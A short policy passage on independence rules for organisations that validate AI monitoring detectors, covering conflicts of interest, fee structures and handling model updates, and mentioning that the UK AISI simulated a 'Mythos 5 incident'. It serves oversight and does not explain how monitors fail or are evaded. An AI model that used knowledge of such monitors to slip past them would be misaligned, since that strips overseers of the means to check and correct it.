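Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. A body that validates detectors should meet at least Anthropic's conditions and should not have sold the detector. If the developer pays for the work, the fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the developer shouldn't be able to replace the validator after a bad one.

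A government institute such as the UK's AISI could meet those conditions, and it has already recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on December 2, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood. A validator should therefore expect many detectors to fail validation, and the commitment should provide for this. For example, when a model update invalidates an old result, the previous duties could stay in force until the validator has tested the new version, which would give the developer a reason to request the test promptly.
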